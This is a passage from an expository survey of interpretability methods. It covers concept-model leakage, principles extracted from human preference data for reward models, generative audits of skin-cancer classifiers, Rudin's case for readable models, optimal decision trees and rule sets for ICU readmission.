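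### Information that leaks past the concepts

Most detectors output a probability instead of a yes or no. Even when a detector is accurate, the exact probability can carry information about the image beyond the feature it is meant to detect. Researchers call this leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured how much a concept detector's outputs reveal beyond the concept itself. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits and trained detectors for "is a four" and "is a five", so the true answer to both was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two detectors' outputs. It would have been right 50% of the time by guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. Some digits look slightly more like a four than others do, so small differences between the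 probabilities revealed something about each digit's shape.

Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model was given concepts for only two of them. Those two facts determine the answer unless exactly one of them is true, which happens half the time. The best possible AUROC from the two facts alone is 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because training had encoded information about the third fact in the outputs for the other two. A specialist reading the model's rules would see only the two familiar concepts, with no sign of the third.

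Rounding every output to yes or no removes much of the leakage. On artificial data, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back down to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative. Some leakage can remain, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image surprisingly well.

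Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, devised a way to find the rules that depend on leakage. They define it as

$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C),$$

where $Y$ is the class, $C$ the true yes-or-no concepts, $\hat{C}$ the detectors' probabilities, and $H$ the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. Their program first grows a tree on the true concepts. It then tries to split each leaf again, using the probabilities of concepts that the path to the leaf has already tested. Such a split cannot depend on whether the concept is present, because every case in the leaf has the same true answer.

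Suppose a tree for knee X-rays has a leaf for "bone spurs present" containing 100 knees, half of them severely arthritic. The uncertainty is 1 bit. If splitting the leaf at a detector probability of 0.9 gives two groups of 50, one with 40 severe cases and the other with 10, the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits. The auditor now knows to investigate this rule. The detector may be more confident when the spurs are large, which would make medical sense, or merely when the image came from a particular machine.

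A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. The one with almost no leakage predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so nothing had to leak through the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On a bird-identification task with only 22 named concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to prevent leakage. The two models recognised the named concepts about equally well and mostly relied on the same ones, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species. Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to prefer the less accurate model, since a partial explanation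 is still useful.

That is a good argument for someone choosing a bird classifier but a weaker one for someone auditing it, because whatever raised accuracy by 26 points is unnamed, and a fault in it would not appear in any rule about the 22 concepts.

### Principles behind people's preferences

Text classifiers raise the same problem, with phrases in place of patches. Some already have readable approximations, such as J-Miner's scorecards. Reward models are a harder and more widely studied case. People compare two answers a language model gave to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then use it to adjust a chatbot's behaviour. People usually don't give reasons for their choices, so nobody can look up what the reward model was supposed to learn.

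*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) recovers principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model reads each pair and proposes reasons for the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the principle picks the answer that people picked. It drops principles that disagree with people's choices more often than they agree, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keeps a short list of the best.

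Findeis and colleagues test a list by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model's choices match people's. This measures accuracy rather than fidelity, because no reward model is involved. Language models already share most common preferences, which complicates the test. On one set of human choices, a model with the list did about as well as a model without it. They therefore also reversed all the choices, so that the worse answer counted as the right one. The model then agreed with 27% of the labels without a list and 66% with one. On a larger sample, the figures were 34% and 61%.

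The principles can expose unwanted habits. In two large collections, "select the response that is overly lengthy" picked the preferred answer about 57% of the time. In two collections, a preference for numbered lists picked the preferred answer more than 70% of the time where it applied. Findeis and colleagues warn that such matches do not show that anyone followed the principle, and that several different lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well.

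Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between the answers. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites its input as a few active features, then describes the difference using about four of 32 features. A language model names each feature after reading five examples. The researchers check the names by asking another language model to apply them to 300 new pairs, and discard those that don't predict when the feature is active. Finally, they estimate each feature's effect on people's choices:

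$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it makes answers longer.

Across seven collections, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Movva and colleagues describe this as 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They compared both sets of predictions with people's choices, not with each other, so the 67% does not measure the features' fidelity to the reward model.

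The features revealed conflicts between collections. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because visitors preferred the unsafe alternative. In another collection, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. When the researchers reversed the choices in 1,000 LMArena pairs with a strong refusal feature, a reward model trained on the altered data picked the safe answer in 46.2% of test questions, up from 8.9%. Inverse Constitutional AI had not found the LMArena preference against refusals.

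A readable principle can still be misleading. In one collection, an answer lost 34 points for mentioning sustainability, although most of the annotators placed themselves on the political left or centre. The examples showed that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. Some annotators also wrote down their reasons, and 60.4% of those reasons matched at least one of the answer pair's active features. But a match is fairly easy to get, since 33.3% of the reasons matched at least one of four features picked at random from the inactive ones.

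The people making these choices were mostly website visitors, Reddit users and recruited annotators, not specialists judging work in their own field, which limits what the results imply for expert labels. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical summaries of texts probably don't capture correctness. A doctor comparing two answers about a drug dose would care mainly about correctness.

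Other researchers look for readable features inside reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes features, named by a language model, that respond to ethical considerations or to structured calculation. *SparseRM* (2025) reports features named "negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks" among the ten most prominent in a model that judges truthfulness. These features are closer to extracted rules because they come from the model's internals. Their names still need the same scrutiny as any concept detector. For example, "the earth is not flat" contains a negation but is true, so a feature that detects negation doesn't reliably indicate falsehood.

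### Two dermatologists and five skin-cancer classifiers

All of these methods need either a list of concepts or a program to name them. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had specialists name the concepts in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps whose makers have not published their training methods. For each classifier, they trained image generators to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images, without knowing which version was which, and recorded every difference they saw.

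Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers. Most of them treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was a classifier that treated darker lesions as less suspicious in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Its developers had never trained it on such images.

The dermatologists also found differences outside the lesion, in hair, skin texture, brown spots and the pinkness of the surrounding skin. Pinkness often varied evenly across the whole image, as it would under different lighting. To confirm its effect, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 images. A pinker tint moved one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, so a change of camera or lighting could alter a diagnosis.

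A rule list built from textbook signs of melanoma would have shown the reliance on pigment, and probably the reversed reading of dark lesions. It would have missed the pink tint, because nobody would have thought to include it as a concept. Patch rules might have missed it too, since the tint is faint and spread over the whole image rather than confined to one patch.

Rules would also have supplied thresholds and combinations of features, which the dermatologists' findings lack. The audit shows how often a feature differed between the two versions and in which direction, but not how pink an image must be before the answer changes, or whether hair matters only when the lesion is dark. DeGrave and colleagues also caution that a feature's frequency does not measure its influence, because a change that is hard to see may have a large effect on the classifier.

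Agreement with the dermatologists did not guarantee quality, either. One of the smartphone apps best matched their judgements of the altered images, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. Without planted faults, nobody can count how many faults the dermatologists missed.

Audits of this kind remain unusual. Stan and colleagues' review found few studies with human subjects. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* applies a related method to eight prediction tasks on eye photographs and chest X-rays. A panel from several disciplines interprets the altered images and considers social as well as medical causes, since a visible feature may reflect how patients live or where they receive care.

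## Is it better to train a rule model from the start?

Rule extraction leaves an auditor with two models to check, the classifier and the rules that describe it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should avoid this by training a readable model from the start.

An explanation that always matches the black box could replace it, because it is a readable model that does the same job. An explanation that agrees with the black box in, say, 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin therefore concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

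### How far the argument holds

The first half holds only if the extracted model matches the original on every possible input. The chest-pain rule matched the network on all 1,000 recorded patients but failed when the ECG machine broke down. An extracted model that matches exactly may also be unreadable, such as a single decision tree that reproduces a forest.

The second half is right about anyone who has only the printed rules. But an auditor who can also query the classifier can run a case through both models to see whether they agree. With 90% fidelity on 1,000 patients, the auditor can set aside the 100 disagreements for a specialist to review. Rules that are wrong in places can still expose a fault, because one suspicious rule, like the finger-clip rule, is enough reason to test the classifier. However, a partly matching rule list can't show that the classifier is free of faults, since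 a fault may lie where the two differ.

Rudin is more concerned that an explanation can give the right answers using the wrong inputs. Her example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The journalists fitted a linear model to the program's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If the effect of age is curved, a linear model would fit it imperfectly, and race could predict some of the error. Testing COMPAS on invented defendants might have shown whether it uses race, but the program is proprietary.

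### Finding a short model directly

For tables of meaningful inputs, Rudin would have a program search for the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}.$$

Older programs such as C4.5 and CART only approximate the best tree, because they pick one question at a time and never reconsider it. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, object that the user can't tell how much better the best tree would have been. Their program finds the best tree and proves it is the best, mostly by ruling out whole families of trees at once.

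Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 per leaf, and the best triage tree so far has four leaves and misclassifies 5% of patients, for a score of 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. The program then considers trees with a leaf that classifies everyone with a slow pulse as able to wait. That leaf misclassifies 8% of all patients. Any such tree needs at least one more leaf, so even if its other leaves made no errors, it would score at least 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. This is worse than 0.09, so the program discards every tree containing that leaf. The final proof covers only the training cases, including any wrong labels among them.

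*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which greedy trees, built one question at a time, were on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal trees, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets. A full search for the optimal tree is slow when there are hundreds of inputs. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree, so their program searches thoroughly there and chooses greedily further down. It runs over 100 times faster than the best exact methods and loses almost no accuracy.

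These programs weaken an old argument for training a network first and extracting rules from it. TREPAN's extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's, but C4.5 is greedy, and an optimal tree might have closed some of the gap. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the statistician Leo Breiman, who gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin says he was grading CART, which he had helped to create, rather than trees in general. Better tree programs could also improve extraction, since an auditor can run them on a classifier's answers instead of the labels.

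### Five rules for readmission to intensive care

A set of rules can be hard to read even when each rule is simple. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* (Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list that classifies anything with feathers as a bird, and anything else with two legs as a chimpanzee. The second rule makes no sense without the first, so the reader of a long list has to keep every earlier rule in mind.

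Their program learns rules whose order doesn't matter. When a patient meets several rules, it pools everyone who meets any of them and calculates the share who had the outcome. Suppose 494 patients meet one rule and 110 of them return to intensive care, while 548 meet another and 109 return. If 200 patients meet both and 50 of those return, a new patient who meets both gets a risk of

$$\frac{110 + 109 - 50}{494 + 548 - 200} = \frac{169}{842} \approx 20\%.$$

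That is close to the risk under either rule alone (22% and 20%), so a doctor can read each rule by itself. But that figure understates the 25% risk among patients who met both. The program tries to avoid such sets by choosing rules according to minimum description length. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) explains that this means minimising the number of bits needed to write down the rules, plus the number needed to write down the labels once the rules are known. An extra rule therefore has to shorten the description of the labels by more bits than it takes to write down the rule.

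Yang and colleagues trained the program on 9,737 intensive-care admissions at a hospital in Leiden and tested it on 2,435 others. The label was an outcome, namely whether the patient returned to intensive or medium care within seven days of moving to an ordinary ward. About 7% did.

| Model | Rules | Conditions per rule | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered rule set | 5 | 2.0 | 0.705 (0.666–0.746) |
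| CART | 27 | 4.2 | 0.686 (0.644–0.724) |
| C4.5 | 250 | 15.9 | 0.561 (0.509–0.614) |
| Random forest | – | – | 0.727 (0.685–0.766) |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | – | – | 0.752 (0.716–0.785) |

Five rules, averaging two conditions each, came within 2.2 points of the random forest and 4.7 points of XGBoost. The test included only about 160 readmissions, so the intervals overlap, but Yang and colleagues accept that the black boxes may capture patterns that the rules can't. The comparison did not include an optimal tree.

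The five rules are quick to read, and one of them looks doubtful. It assigns a 13% risk to patients who had at least six potassium measurements on their first day and had not come from heart or chest surgery. The rule counts the measurements regardless of their results. Like the asthma rule, it partly reflects what staff did, and it could fail if the hospital changed its testing routine. Training a rule model directly does not prevent such faults, but a reader who spots one knows that it is in the model and not a by-product of extraction. Other faults can't be spotted by reading the rules. For example, the data did not include do-not-resuscitate orders, and patients with such orders would not return to intensive care, so the model may rate some very sick people as low-risk. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the rules with clinicians.

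### Why noisy labels favour simple models

Rudin says that simple models often match complex ones on tabular data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer an explanation based on label noise. If a share $\rho$ of labels flips at random, a model with a true error rate of $e$ will appear to have an error rate of

$$e_{\text{noisy}} = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e.$$

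Suppose a complex model has a true error rate of 5% and a simple one 7%. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the models appear to have error rates of 23% and 24.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. With 1,000 test patients, the standard error of each estimate also nearly doubles, from about 0.7 points to 1.3.

Noise also affects training, because a complex model can fit the flipped labels and then do well on the training cases but worse on new ones. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation will switch to a simpler kind of model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that this happens even when a complex process generated the data. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees.

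The last part of the explanation uses the Rashomon ratio, which *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced as the share of all models of a given kind that are nearly as good as the best one. The ratio is higher for shallow trees than for deep ones, because each extra level adds far more bad trees than good ones. When a large share of models is good, an even simpler good model is likely to exist. Semenova and colleagues found the expected pattern on 19 datasets, but they acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments.

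Expert labels are often very noisy, so a short rule list trained on them may well perform as well as a network. The noise includes slips, disagreements between nurses, and the effects of signs that nobody recorded, such as pallor. The last two count as noise only if the model can't infer from its inputs who was on duty or which patients were pale.

A belief that all the experts share, like the nurses' belief about young women with a fast pulse, does not count, and a simple model can copy it as well as a network can. A simple model can also match a complex one on noisy labels and still be less accurate. In the example above, the complex model was 2 points better when scored against the truth, and cleaner labels or more cases might have made that advantage usable.

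Noise also causes a problem for anyone who wants a single set of rules. As Semenova and colleagues added noise to their 12 datasets, the number of nearly optimal trees tended to grow, and on most of the datasets those trees also disagreed more about individual cases. A short tree may therefore be easy to find because there are many of them, but a patient's class may depend on which one the program returns.

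### Where the complex model stays ahead

In her 2025 essay, Rudin separates noisy problems from those in which the input determines the answer, as a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Large networks perform far better on the second kind, which includes most work on images and language. Medical images do not fit this division neatly. Radiologists often disagree about chest X-rays, so the labels are noisy, but a short rule about pixels would still be useless because noise favours short rules only when the inputs are individually meaningful.

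Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, doubts that regression models or decision trees can replace a deep network that excels at a clinical task. He argues that the case against a trade-off between accuracy and readability is empirical, so a new kind of network could overturn it for any particular task. He also finds the line between readable models and models explained after training blurry. One of his examples is a mammogram network that highlights parts of the image and compares them with typical lesions it has learned. He asks whether building the highlighting into the network's last layers makes it any more faithful than adding it afterwards. The network's AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and it is unclear how well an unconstrained network would have done. Grote still prefers models that people understand reasonably well and that behave steadily across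 hospitals, partly as a value judgement.

Rudin's advice also comes too late for an auditor whose hospital has already bought a black box. A rule model trained on the same labels would describe the labels, not the program in use. It could still serve as a benchmark. Rudin gives a three-rule model that predicts rearrest within two years, an outcome label, for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
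- anyone with more than three.

On records from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms that long will contain a mistake. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making sellers report how accurate readable models are. An auditor can ask a seller for that figure even without such a law.

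### Training a network that a tree can follow

A developer who wants to keep a network can train it to be easier to describe. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty during training for the average path length, the average number of questions a case passes through in a tree fitted to the network's current answers. In the triage tree, 120 of 1,000 patients need one question, 680 need two and 200 need three, for an average of 2.08. If describing the network's behavior started to take eight questions, the penalty would rise.

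Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps, and one cannot tell from a fitted tree which adjustments would shorten its paths. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. They also fit a separate tree to each of several expert-defined patient groups, based for instance on severity of illness, and penalise mainly the groups with the longest paths. When they penalised the sum of the path lengths over all groups, training tended to oversimplify the easy groups and leave the hard ones complicated.

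The trees matched their networks in 87.6% to 91.0% of cases on six datasets. Two of these were medical, and their labels recorded which treatments intensive-care patients were receiving and how patients with HIV responded to drugs. Wu and colleagues do not want perfect fidelity, because they want the network to be able to depart from the tree in difficult cases. This is reasonable for prediction but awkward for an audit, since a specialist would probably most want the difficult cases explained. The fidelity is also no better than the 86% to 96% that TREPAN achieved on networks trained without such a penalty, although the tasks differ and each question in a TREPAN tree could contain several conditions.

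One HIV specialist compared a tree from the penalised network with a tree trained directly on the same high-risk patients. He preferred the network's tree because it used more genetic information about the virus. This is a single opinion, but it suggests that a network can sometimes lead to a more useful tree than the labels alone.

### Replacing the network with its rules

In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie use the network only as a step towards the rules. They fit a tree to its outputs, convert the tree's paths into rules and build a new classifier that computes only those rules, so the rules describe the classifier in use exactly. To shorten the list, they keep the rules with the highest Shapley values, which measure a rule's average effect on the output across all combinations of the other rules.

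| Label | Network accuracy | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour malignant or benign | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes or not | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

Replacing the network with the selected rules lowered accuracy by 2 points on one task and 4 on the other. Shortening the lists seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. Judging from the published accuracies, the breast tumour test set had about 170 patients, so the rise from 89% to 92% is a difference of about five patients. Alsowail and colleagues also appear to have compared rule lists on the same patients they used for the final scores, which would favour whichever list happened to suit those patients.

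The researchers define fidelity to the original network but do not report it. The omission matters little once the network is no longer used, because an auditor can judge the rules by their accuracy and by whether specialists accept them. But if the network is used only to produce rules, those rules should be better than rules learned directly from the labels. The researchers did not test an optimal tree or an unordered rule set on the same patients for comparison.
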